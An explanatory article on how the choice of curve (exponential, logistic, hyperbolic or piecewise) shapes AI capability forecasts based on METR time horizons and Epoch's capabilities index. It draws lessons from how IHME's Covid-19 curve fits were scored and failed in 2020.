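# Choosing a Curve for AI Capability Forecasts When the Right Model Is Unknown

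## Curve families and why the choice matters

Extrapolating AI capability means fitting a curve to past measurements of what AI systems can do and extending it to a later date. Forecasters use the method to estimate, for example, when an AI will be able to finish software work that takes a programmer a month. Before fitting, the forecaster has to choose a type of curve, which statisticians call the functional form, and this choice is harder than most of the arithmetic. The curve might grow at a steady rate, level off, keep speeding up, or change pace at a certain date. Several forms often fit the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

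*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a typical forecast of this kind. In January 2026, the best AI that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, had measured succeeded about half the time on software tasks of about five hours. That length had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent progress looked faster, so Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March a newer model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the forecast was far too low. Every step of the forecast relies on a doubling time, and so assumes that task length doubles at a fairly steady pace.

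### Two measures of capability

METR calls its measure the time horizon. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled human needs, that the AI completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with about 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research, ranging from a few seconds of work to many hours. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and for each AI they fitted a curve for the chance of success:

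p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The chance of success is therefore one half exactly when t equals h, the time horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimate GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes. They also point out that an AI's release date plays no part in estimating its horizon. So when horizons plotted against release dates fall near an exponential, that is a finding about AI and not something the method forces.

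METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, despite its name, the horizon measures the difficulty of a task and not how long an AI can work alone; AIs usually finish several times faster than the humans did. The estimates are also rough. In a later METR note, one of the paper's main authors gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and says the error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

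The research group Epoch AI publishes the other series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single number. Where the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which benchmark is harder, and a model earns a higher index for doing well on the harder ones. The index can therefore continue after any single benchmark becomes too easy to tell models apart. Since 2026, Epoch AI has used a Bayesian model to produce the estimates, which gives them better-justified error bars, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026).

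The ECI has no unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on its scale and GPT-5 scores 150, but nobody can say what those 20 points amount to in hours of work or in anything else outside the index. Epoch AI calls a bare ECI value "an abstract number" and converts it back into expected benchmark scores to make it concrete. This difference from the time horizon matters for curve fitting. A steady doubling of the time horizon is a straight line only on a logarithmic axis, whereas analysts look for straight lines in the ECI directly. In practice they compare the ECI with the logarithm of the time horizon, though it is disputed whether equal steps on either scale represent equal progress.

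### Four growth laws

A growth law gives the speed, dx/dt, at which a quantity x grows at each level of x. Here x is capability, such as a time horizon in hours, and t is time.

The exponential law is dx/dt = r·x. Growth is proportional to size, so x doubles every ln 2 / r (about 0.69/r) units of time. On a logarithmic axis the curve is a straight line with slope r.

The logistic law adds a ceiling K: dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K). While x is tiny compared with K the bracket is close to 1, and the curve is almost exponential. As x rises the bracket shrinks. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, and then fades until x settles just under K. (The S-shaped function σ in the time-horizon formula is the same mathematical object doing a different job. It describes how one AI's success varies with task length, and its ceiling is 1 by definition. The ceiling of a logistic trend over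 time is an unknown that the forecaster must estimate.)

The hyperbolic law is dx/dt = r·x^(1+ε), where ε is positive and often small. Because x grows faster than in proportion to its size, each doubling takes only 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite period, and x becomes infinite at t = 1/(ε·r·x₀^ε), where x₀ is its starting value. "Superexponential" covers any growth whose doubling time shrinks, whether or not it reaches infinity. For most quantities, an infinite value would disprove the law. But as Kwa and colleagues note, an AI that could do every task human experts can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon by definition.

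A piecewise curve uses one growth rate up to a break date T and another after it: dx/dt = r₁·x before T and r₂·x from T on. The growth rate may rise or fall at T.

Epidemiologists use closely related growth laws. In *GrowthPredict*, Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024) model cumulative cases C in the rising phase of an outbreak with dC/dt = r·C^p, where p lies between 0 and 1. Growth is linear at p = 0 and exponential at p = 1. Intermediate values describe diseases such as Ebola, whose cases tend to grow more slowly than an exponential because it spreads through close contact. When p is above 1, the formula gives the hyperbolic law.

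The exponential is also a special or limiting case of each of the other three forms. It results when the logistic ceiling is high enough, ε shrinks towards zero, or the two rates of a piecewise curve are equal. Data that look exponential therefore cannot rule out these forms, only a low ceiling, a large ε, or a big break that has already happened.

### One starting point, four futures

Suppose an AI's time horizon is one hour today and doubles over the first four months, close to the pace METR (2026) measured for models released since 2023. The table continues from there with one invented curve from each family. The last column gives the date when the horizon passes 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as one month of human work.

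| Curve | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Passes 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: a doubling every 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours | about month 30 |
| Logistic: ceiling of 50 hours | 7 hours | 28 hours | 46 hours | never |
| Hyperbolic: each doubling takes 10% less time | 10 hours | 415 hours | 3.8 million hours | about month 22 |
| Piecewise: 6-month doublings from month 12 | 8 hours | 32 hours | 128 hours | about month 38 |

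In the exponential row, the horizon doubles three times a year. The logistic row uses the same r, 0.173 per month, so its horizon is 1.96 hours at month 4 and passes its inflection point of 25 hours around month 22. In the hyperbolic row, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. These times add up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at month 40. (In the formula, ε is about 0.152 and r about 0.164.) The hyperbolic horizon at month 36 is 3.8 million hours, or about 1,900 years of one person's full-time work, which suggests that either the trend or the meaning of "time horizon" would break down before then.

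All four curves lie between 2.7 and 2.9 hours at month 6, and between 7 and a little over 10 hours at month 12. METR's estimates are usually uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a model measured at 8 hours could have a true value anywhere from 4 to 16 hours. A forecaster at month 12 therefore could not use the newest model alone to distinguish the curves. Using the whole series helps somewhat, because errors on different models tend to go in the same direction and so distort the slope less than the individual points. But the forecaster needs the answer at month 12, and the curves differ plainly only around month 24, when the highest is 15 times the lowest.

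### Parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values to use in a chosen type of curve, such as whether an exponential's doubling time is six months or eight. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which type of curve is right.

The parameters of the time-horizon trend are fairly well constrained. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Extrapolated over three years, the ends of that interval give 24-fold and 97-fold growth, a fourfold spread. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), later allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR's method treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons of individual models changed much more.

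None of this bears on whether the trend will stay exponential, and the usual way of computing an interval shows why. Chowell and colleagues fit a curve to the data, then use that curve, plus random noise, to simulate 300 data sets. They refit the same type of curve to each one, extend all 300 curves into the future, and take the middle 95% of the results as the forecast's interval. If the chosen type is exponential, all 300 curves are exponentials of varying steepness, and none levels off or reaches infinity, so the interval covers only what could happen if the chosen type is right.

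The same limit applies to the forecast Kwa and colleagues made from their own trend. Their 80% interval for the first AI with a one-month horizon was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. They say it leaves out future changes in the trend and the question of whether their tasks resemble real work, which together account for "the majority of our uncertainty".

The date at which the data begin is also a structural choice, although it rarely looks like one. A forecaster who starts the fit in 2024 is in effect fitting a piecewise curve and discarding the earlier piece. METR fitted exponentials to its revised measurements and got doubling times of about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The interval around the 131-day estimate, 107 to 161 days, contains neither of the other two. Three more years at these rates would multiply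 the horizon by about 48, 330 and 5,300, respectively.

The assumed acceleration can matter even more. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one setting controls how quickly successive doublings get easier. According to the author's note for METR, changing that setting alone can shift the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to estimate it.

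### How to check a forecast

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is a 60% interval, because it leaves a fifth of the probability on each side. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside such intervals. Over many forecasts, 95% intervals should contain about 95% of outcomes. Neglected structural uncertainty tends to show up as low coverage, because intervals computed from the wrong functional form miss too often. Measuring coverage takes many forecasts, since a single hit or miss is very little evidence.

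To test a curve without waiting for new data, an analyst can run a backtest, which fits the curve to older data and compares its forecast with held-out recent data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for the ECI. It fits each candidate curve to scores up to June 2024, measures the forecast error over the following six months, then adds the next model and repeats. Several faster-than-linear curves did well, so the results don't identify a precise growth rate. A backtest can only test a curve against what has already happened, so if a series has never slowed, it can't show whether a logistic curve would predict a slowdown correctly.

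A baseline forecast is a deliberately naive one, such as "no change from the last measurement". A model that is no more accurate than the baseline on new data adds no forecasting value, however closely it fits past data.

AI forecasters have few opportunities to run these checks. Kwa and colleagues had 12 frontier models to cover six years, and a forecast for 2030 can't be scored until 2030. Epidemic forecasters have far more opportunities, because health agencies publish new counts every day or week for many places at once, and a four-week forecast can be scored within a month. During the Covid-19 pandemic, forecasters chose among the same families of curve, published their predictions before the outcome was known, and had them scored afterwards. Epidemics differ from AI in that they eventually run short of people to infect, which guarantees a ceiling of some kind, and the public changes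 its behaviour when cases climb. Nobody has shown that AI capability has a ceiling anywhere near its present level. But in both fields, a forecaster partway up the curve can have a good fit and still not see where growth will slow.

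## What scoring pandemic curve fits after the fact has shown

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington, began forecasting American deaths from Covid-19 by fitting a curve to the deaths so far. Its first forecast, on 26 March, was about 81,000 deaths over the next four months. An official cited the model at a White House briefing three days later, and it became one of the most influential models in the country. By the end of May 107,000 Americans had died of the disease and IHME had dropped the curve. Because IHME published dated forecasts for every state, other researchers could check them day by day against what happened.

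### IHME's curve

The core of the model is a formula for the cumulative death rate D in one place on day t:

D(t) = (p/2) · [1 + erf(α · (t − β))]

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter p is the final death rate, β is the day on which the curve is steepest, and α sets how quickly the wave passes. Daily deaths are the slope of D:

D′(t) = (p · α / √π) · exp(−α² · (t − β)²)

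This is the bell curve of the normal distribution. It depends on time only through the squared distance from β, so daily deaths ten days after the peak must equal those ten days before it. On the peak day D equals p/2, so the final toll must be twice the toll at the peak.

The square also makes the wave end quickly. If a state had 100 deaths a day 20 days before a peak of 1,000 a day, it would have 100 a day again 20 days after the peak. By 40 days after the peak, daily deaths would be a tenth to the fourth power, or one ten-thousandth, of their peak value, which is one death every ten days. (A logistic curve is symmetric too, but with the same starting figures it would still give about three deaths a day at that point.) Fitting this formula to the rising half of a wave also determines the falling half, before there are any data on the fall.

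IHME tried other S-shaped curves but kept the Gaussian because it fit the data better, according to *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (IHME, 2020). In late March a good fit was weak evidence, because only Wuhan had been through a complete wave and deaths were still rising in most other places. IHME therefore fitted all the places together, with separate parameters for each but a shared pattern behind them. It tied each place's peak date to when that place had closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home, and it took the size of that effect from Wuhan. It also assumed that every American state without such measures would adopt them within a week.

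*Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* (Findl and Suárez, 2021) traces the symmetric wave to Farr's law, an old rule that epidemics rise and fall in a bell shape, and notes that deaths in Wuhan roughly followed that shape. The pattern did not hold elsewhere. In Spain, for example, daily deaths stayed near their peak for a while and then fell more slowly than they had risen.

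IHME also had reasons to avoid the standard alternative, the SEIR model. An SEIR model divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, or removed by recovery or death, and calculates how people move from each group to the next. In early 2020 such models generally implied that 25% to 90% of the population could catch the virus unless governments intervened, which meant millions of deaths. Wuhan's epidemic had peaked well before infections reached that range, after strict social distancing. SEIR models also needed transmission figures that nobody yet had for the new virus, so modellers borrowed them from other diseases. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, mainly wanted to know "when will the peak be because that's what hospitals need to plan".

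Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) published their objections in *Caution Warranted* on 14 April, before the outcome was known. They wrote that IHME's projections came from a statistical model with "no epidemiologic basis", and that several curves can fit the early part of an epidemic while implying different durations and death tolls. IHME's intervals were already wide, but they left out structural uncertainty, the chance that the curve was of the wrong type. Readers were treating the upper limit as a worst case when it described only one scenario.

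### Six weeks of revisions

On 27 March the model forecast 10,243 deaths in New York State, with a range of 5,167 to 26,444. Three days later it forecast 15,546, with a range of 8,016 to 22,255. The central forecast had risen by half, while the upper limit had fallen. By 22 June the state had counted 31,125 deaths, well above both upper limits.

On 17 April IHME replaced its symmetric bell curve, for places with enough data, with a weighted sum of 13 copies spaced two days apart, and estimated the weights from the data. The sum can be flat-topped and lopsided. But after the last copy peaks, 12 days after the original peak date, the sum falls as steeply as a single bell curve, so the revision only delayed the quick end that the model predicted. IHME now expected 60,308 American deaths by the end of July, with a range of 34,063 to 140,381.

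The last forecast from the curve alone was 72,433 deaths by 4 August. When IHME withdrew it on 4 May, Johns Hopkins University had already counted more than 68,000, as the news site GeekWire reported, so the forecast allowed for only about 4,400 more deaths in three months. That day IHME (2020) combined the curve with a transmission model that accounted for people's movements and the lifting of restrictions, and the forecast rose to 134,475, with a range of 95,092 to 242,890. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2020), by a team that included IHME's own forecasters, reports that IHME dropped the Gaussian altogether later that month. From 29 May, IHME used a spline, a flexible curve with no fixed overall shape, to relate deaths to cases, and an SEIR model to extend the forecast.

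Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, defends the IHME model by pointing out that its web page carried the heading "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Much of the country never imposed such measures. On this reading, the figure of 60,000 deaths was conditional, so the actual toll of 107,000 by the end of May can't refute it. Schroeder admits that Murray himself spoke of the model as a forecast. The defence is a good one for the long-range totals, but it doesn't help with next-day forecasts, because closing schools this week has almost no effect on how many people die tomorrow.

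### How often the intervals missed

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) scored those next-day forecasts by checking whether each state's reported deaths fell within the 95% interval that IHME had published for that day. For the first version of the model, between 51% and 76% of states fell outside the interval, depending on the day, when about 5% should have. The April versions did better on this measure because their intervals were much wider; their central forecasts were no more accurate. After the May revision the intervals narrowed again, and 45% of next-day death counts fell within them.

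Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, ran a similar test on four models for New York State between 25 March and 5 June. Only 10.2% of forecasts came within 10% of the deaths later reported, and accuracy did not depend on how far ahead they were made. The table gives the share of days on which actual deaths fell outside the 95% interval.

| Model | Forecasts | Outside the 95% interval |
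|---|---|---|
| IHME, first version | 24–31 March | 45.7% |
| IHME, April version | 3 April–3 May | 26.0% |
| IHME, May version | from 4 May | 47.4% |
| Youyang Gu, an independent modeller | whole period | 31.1% |
| University of Texas | one day ahead / 14 days ahead | 14.6% / 67.5% |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | one day ahead / 14 days ahead | 40.0% / 9.1% |

IHME's April intervals for New York were between 300 and 2,000 daily deaths wide, and a quarter of the outcomes still fell outside them. Los Alamos came closest to 95% coverage in longer-range forecasts, but it published nothing before 16 April, by which time New York had made its main decisions.

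Some of the inaccuracy came from the data. Chin and colleagues compared five public sources for New York's daily deaths and found large disagreements. One series had a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of a correction, and another jumped in May when it began to include probable cases. It is hard to forecast within 10% when the counts themselves differ by more than that. But a 95% interval for reported deaths should allow for erratic reporting, so bad data are a better excuse for the central forecasts than for the intervals.

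IHME's interval calculation also had a technical fault. IHME fitted cumulative deaths, and Acar, Er and colleagues (2021) explain in *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey* that the calculation treated each day's total as an independent observation, although it contains the previous day's total. This made the curve appear better supported than it was. They used the same bell curve for Turkey but fitted daily counts. The Texas group made the same correction, according to Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024) in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In New York, the Texas model then had the best next-day coverage of the four models but the worst at 14 days, when it tended to forecast too few deaths. This may be because a better treatment of daily noise improves the first days of a forecast but does not correct a curve that bends down too soon.

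IHME's forecasts of hospital demand in New York were wrong in both directions. In late March it forecast far too many occupied intensive-care beds for 1 April, and the true number fell outside its intervals even though they were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April it forecast too few. In late April it predicted that New York would have no Covid patients in intensive care by mid-May, when the state still had many.

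### Curve fits and transmission models over a year

The IHME example covers only one model in one spring. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared types of model on a much larger scale, using the public collection of forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up with the University of Massachusetts Amherst. From April 2020 to March 2021, the collection gathered 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models, covering 57 places and horizons of one to 20 weeks. About half of the modelling groups used mechanistic models, which represent how infection spreads and were mostly of the SEIR kind. Another 38% used non-mechanistic methods, including curve fits, regressions and machine learning, and about 12% combined several models.

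Researchers compared each model type's per-capita error in forecasting deaths with that of a baseline that held deaths at their last observed level. They adjusted for place, date and forecast horizon so that models gained no advantage from covering only easy weeks. Errors grew by about 8% with each extra week of horizon. Non-mechanistic models were more accurate than ordinary mechanistic ones at short range, but less accurate beyond four to five weeks.

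Mechanistic models that used state-resetting did best, on average, at both short and long range. An ordinary SEIR simulation runs forward from an initial number of infections, so its count of currently infected people may have drifted from the true number by the time the forecast begins. With state-resetting, the modeller first adjusts the simulated numbers to match the latest reported deaths and cases, then runs the simulation forward. Curve fits stay close to recent data by construction, which probably explains part of their short-range advantage.

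The collection's "IHME-CurveFit" was one of the best models at long range, but IHME had changed it from a curve fit to a mechanistic model early in the study period and kept the old name. *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, IHME's own paper on the new model, reports that among models released in June 2020 the new model had a median error of 20.2% at ten weeks, against an average of 32.6% across the groups compared. This result fits the wider pattern, but the two IHME models also forecast different months, and April was harder to forecast than June.

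Rahmandad and colleagues then built a small model of their own, SEIRb, to test which features mattered. It has the four usual groups of people and one addition, a transmission rate that depends on how dangerous the epidemic currently seems:

transmission = b · w / (1 + a · f)^g

Here b is the transmission rate when nobody is taking precautions, w is a seasonal factor, and f is the recent death rate as people perceive it, with a delay. The parameters a and g set how strongly people react. If a · f equals 1 and g equals 1, fear halves transmission. When deaths rise, people and governments become more careful, and deaths fall. Caution then fades and the next wave starts, so the model produces repeated waves without any outside trigger.

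One study fitted SEIRb, an SEIR model with a behavioural response, to the data available on each of 46 Sundays, forecast 20 weeks ahead for 53 places, and scored 46,116 forecasts. SEIRb outperformed the median of all the models, which is hard to beat because outliers have little effect on a median, and it ranked second at horizons beyond five weeks. Removing the behavioural response reduced accuracy the most, leaving an ordinary SEIR model that was much worse than the median forecast and worse than most individual models. Removing state-resetting noticeably reduced accuracy at short horizons but made no difference beyond eight weeks. Removing the seasonal factor reduced accuracy most at long horizons.

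IHME was right in March 2020 that a transmission model with no change in behaviour would fail. But it built the effect that behaviour change had in Wuhan into the shape of its own curve, so the curve could not adjust when Americans behaved differently.

This result calls for caution. The link between model type and accuracy is a correlation, and skilled teams may have preferred state-resetting models. SEIRb also benefited from hindsight, since its designers already knew that waves of caution had driven the epidemic. Epidemics in American states tended to rise and fall together, so a model that got the autumn of 2020 right by luck would score well in dozens of states at once, and the 490,210 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests.

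Some evidence also counts against mechanistic models. Sudhakar and colleagues scored the later Texas forecasts for the Austin area, made with an elaborate SEIR-type model, on 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022. The model forecast too many hospital and intensive-care patients, especially 15 to 20 days ahead and during surges. Knowing how a disease spreads is evidently not enough to forecast it accurately. Friedman and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their 2020 survey and explained that exponential growth in cases rarely lasts because people respond to it, which the models left out.

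Even the better models lost accuracy quickly. In the published version of that survey, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that for models released in October 2020, the median error in total deaths rose from 1.0% at one week to 26.9% at twelve weeks. The errors in predicting new deaths were larger than these figures suggest, because a country's total on any date consists mostly of deaths that had already happened when the forecast came out. Many of the CDC models failed to beat a baseline that assumed no change.

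### Epidemics and AI progress as forecasting problems

Epidemiologists knew in March 2020 what would eventually stop the growth in infections, but not at what level. SEIR models without a behavioural response allowed up to 90% of the population to become infected, while Jewell and colleagues worked out that IHME's curve implied less than 5%. There is no agreed account of what would stop the growth in AI capabilities. A shortage of chips, electricity, money or new ideas might, but forecasters can't use any of these to calculate the time horizon at which progress would level off. Progress may also accelerate if AI systems speed up the research that improves them.

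Covid also provides much more evidence than AI progress does. It arrived in many places and in several waves, and even correlated waves give forecasters repeated chances to see a peak. The trend in METR's time horizon has happened only once. Individual benchmarks do provide many short S-shaped curves, but they level off because the test has run out of questions, which doesn't show where AI itself would level off.

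The shape of an AI trend also depends partly on the scale used, unlike the shape of a wave of deaths. Chin and colleagues found five versions of New York's daily deaths, but all five were attempts to count the same thing, so whether the wave was symmetric is a matter of fact. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no unit, so its points could be stretched or squeezed until a straight line became a curve.

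Comparing epidemic forecasts with AI forecasts requires converting their horizons to doublings, because an error in the growth rate compounds with each doubling. Five weeks is a long horizon in an epidemic but a short one in AI, where the frontier may not move in that time. American Covid deaths doubled about every three days in late March 2020. For AI, the table uses METR's doubling times of 131 days (models since 2023) and 89 days (models since 2024).

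| Forecast | Doubling time | Doublings ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Covid deaths, next day | 3 days | 0.3 |
| Covid deaths, 14 days | 3 days | 4.7 |
| Covid deaths, 5 weeks | 3 days | 11.7 |
| Covid deaths, 5 weeks, in a slow surge | 5 weeks | 1 |
| AI time horizon, 1 year | 131 days | 2.8 |
| AI time horizon, 3 years | 131 days | 8.4 |
| AI time horizon, 3 years | 89 days | 12.3 |

By this measure, a one-year forecast of the time horizon resembles a forecast of Covid deaths eight days ahead in March 2020, a range at which forecasters did badly. A three-year AI forecast corresponds to looking roughly four or five weeks ahead that spring, by which time the first American wave had passed its peak. If deaths had kept doubling at the March rate, they would have doubled 28 times in twelve weeks, enough to turn one death into 268 million. Useful long-range epidemic forecasts predicted when growth would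 stop and what would follow.

The "four to five weeks" found by Rahmandad and colleagues means little outside epidemics. Their year of data included fast growth, slow growth and decline, so five weeks could span many doublings or less than one. We therefore can't multiply that figure by some factor and conclude that AI curve fits are reliable for, say, 18 months.

The mechanistic models scored best using knowledge that AI forecasters lack, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the lessons transfer. Epidemiologists had studied the rules of contagion for a century, and they could use daily death counts to estimate the parameters. A mechanistic model of AI progress, such as the AI Futures Project's timelines model, may have the right structure and still forecast no better than a straight line, because there is little data to estimate the parameter that matters most. SEIRb estimated the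 equivalent parameter, the strength of people's reaction, separately for every state.

The typical direction of error in epidemic forecasts does not carry over to AI either. Exponential forecasts of epidemics were too high because frightened people changed their behaviour, and IHME's curve was too low because its shape required the epidemic to end early. AI has shown neither pattern so far. Cotra's forecast for 2026 assumed steady doubling and was too low within two months. The bending of epidemic curves is therefore not a reason to lower an exponential forecast for AI.

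The faults in IHME's method don't depend on what the curve describes. IHME picked the S-curve that fitted best when almost every wave was still rising, and that fit did not indicate how well the curve would predict the descent. IHME calculated its intervals as if the chosen curve were right, and they missed half the outcomes just one day ahead, or a third of a doubling. AI forecasts use the same kind of interval over eight or twelve doublings. When IHME widened its intervals, coverage went up but the central forecasts stayed as poor as before. Wide intervals on an AI forecast represent uncertainty more honestly than narrow ones, but they don't show that the forecaster has found the right curve.

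Schroeder's distinction applies with little change. A straight line through past time horizons projects what will happen if the causes of past growth, such as spending on chips, keep growing as they did. Anyone who offers it as a forecast also needs to give a probability that those causes will keep growing at that pace.

The AI equivalent of state-resetting is extending the trend from the latest measured model instead of from the fitted line. This keeps the forecast up to date, but METR's estimates can be off by a factor of two, which is 131 days of progress at the pace since 2023. In SEIRb the benefit of resetting wore off after eight weeks. In AI, the starting point also matters less the further ahead the forecast goes, because the growth rate increasingly determines the forecast.

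The baseline needs the most adjustment for AI. "No change" was a strong forecast for Covid because, according to Rahmandad and colleagues, people become more cautious as deaths rise and less cautious as they fall, which keeps pushing the epidemic back towards a steady level. No similar effect is visible in AI. With a doubling every 131 days, a forecast of no change would be too low by a factor of about seven after one year. In AI, the naive forecast that is hard to beat is that the recent doubling time will continue. A logistic, hyperbolic or mechanistic model has to beat that forecast on data it was not fitted to.

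## Comparing candidate curves on the same data

Before comparing curves, an analyst picks a scale for capability, a way of measuring error and a list of models to treat as data points. Each choice can change which curve ranks first. The analyst then computes the usual fit scores. A good fit score doesn't show that a curve forecasts well, so the last step is a backtest.

### The scale

The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the unit. Suppose an index score y climbs in a straight line, y = y₀ + v·t, and the time horizon depends on the score as h = A·exp(c·y). Then the horizon doubles every ln 2 / (c·v) units of time. An analyst who plots y would report constant progress and one who plots h would report exponential growth, but both would forecast the same horizon for any date.

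AI data come close to this case. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's results with an item response model, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale. The model estimates each task's difficulty for AIs from the AIs' successes and failures, the time humans needed and the task's family of similar tasks. It also gives each AI an ability score with no unit, much like the ECI. Once shifted and rescaled, these scores matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

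Some critics conclude that neither benchmark scores nor time horizons in hours are a privileged measure of capability. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that slopes and inflection points in benchmark scores have no real meaning unless the scores have natural units, and that most don't. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75%, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, but Opus 4.5's time horizon in hours is roughly double GPT-5's and triple o3's. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) doubted that a person who scored 75% would be three times as good a software engineer as someone who scored 65%.

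The reply is that hours mean something outside the test, because employers pay for them. A manager can act on hearing that an AI has a 50% chance of completing a week-long project, whereas an ECI of 160 gives no such guidance. In the same discussion, a METR researcher also defended the exponential link, arguing that if each more complex task consists of several simpler ones, as buying groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back, the time multiplies with every step up in complexity. But the researcher guessed that an AI with twice the horizon might make long projects only about 1.2 times faster, because the user would step in half as often but spend longer each time.

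Equal jumps in task length are also not equal jumps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. The growth rate also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, redefines it as the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human professionals. On METR's data, this horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

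For someone who needs to know when AI will manage month-long tasks, the practical argument is stronger, because the question is in hours and so the forecast has to be in hours or their logarithm. A given curve crosses 167 hours on the same date on either axis. But progress can be accelerating on one scale and not on another, so anyone who claims that it is accelerating has to name the scale.

The names of the curves also change with the scale, which causes a lot of confusion when people compare studies. The left column of the table gives the shape an analyst might fit to the logarithm of the horizon.

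| Shape in log hours | The same curve in hours |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential, with a constant doubling time |
| Upward-bending quadratic | Superexponential, but finite at every date |
| Exponential | Double exponential: the number of doublings per year itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbola | Infinite at a finite date |
| S-curve | Superexponential at first, then slower, then flat at a ceiling |

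### The error measure

Most fitting software chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors. Suppose a curve overestimates the horizons of two AIs by 20%, and their actual horizons are 5 minutes and 300 minutes. In raw minutes the errors are 1 and 60, and their squares are 1 and 3,600. In logarithms both errors are ln 1.2, or about 0.18, so the two AIs count equally.

Suppose seven AIs have horizons of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 minutes, and a curve misses each by 20%. The squared errors in raw minutes are 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096. The last model accounts for 75% of the total and the last two for 94%, so a fit in raw minutes depends mostly on the newest models. METR's data put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes, and predicting zero for it would add only about as much squared error as missing a 300-minute horizon by 4 minutes.

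Logarithms also suit the noise in the measurements. Plain least squares assumes that all points have roughly the same typical error. METR's errors are about a factor of two in each direction, so they are similar in size in logs but very different in minutes. A 300-minute estimate could easily be 150 minutes too high, while a 4-minute estimate is likely to be off by only a few minutes.

The drawback of fitting in logs is that an old model with a horizon of a few seconds counts as much as one that works for hours, although the old model's exact horizon hardly matters for a forecast of 2030. Fitting in raw minutes makes recent models count for more, but readers may not notice that it does. An analyst can get a similar effect openly by starting the series later or giving recent models larger weights.

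Curves can be compared directly only if their errors are measured the same way. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reported an error of 27 for a sigmoid fitted in raw minutes and 340 for METR's exponential, which METR had fitted in logs. They acknowledge that the two errors are not directly comparable.

### Which models count as data points

Forecasters usually include a model only if it beat every earlier model when it came out. Epoch AI compared this rule with three alternatives in its study of whether AI progress has sped up. The first kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second used the best score so far on each day, which stays flat between records. The third joined the records with straight lines, which keeps frequent releases from looking like fast progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions held under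 all four rules.

The record rule is biased upward because a model can set a record through a lucky measurement. Suppose several models have the same true horizon and METR measures each with independent errors, 95% of which are within a factor of two. The highest of two such measurements overstates the true horizon by about 22% on average, and the highest of five by about 51%. If labs release models more often, the overstatement grows, and part of that growth looks like acceleration. The errors in METR's series tend to be correlated, so the real bias is smaller. Still, the record rule depends on whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above the previous best, a distinction that METR (2026) cautions it makes little sense to care about.

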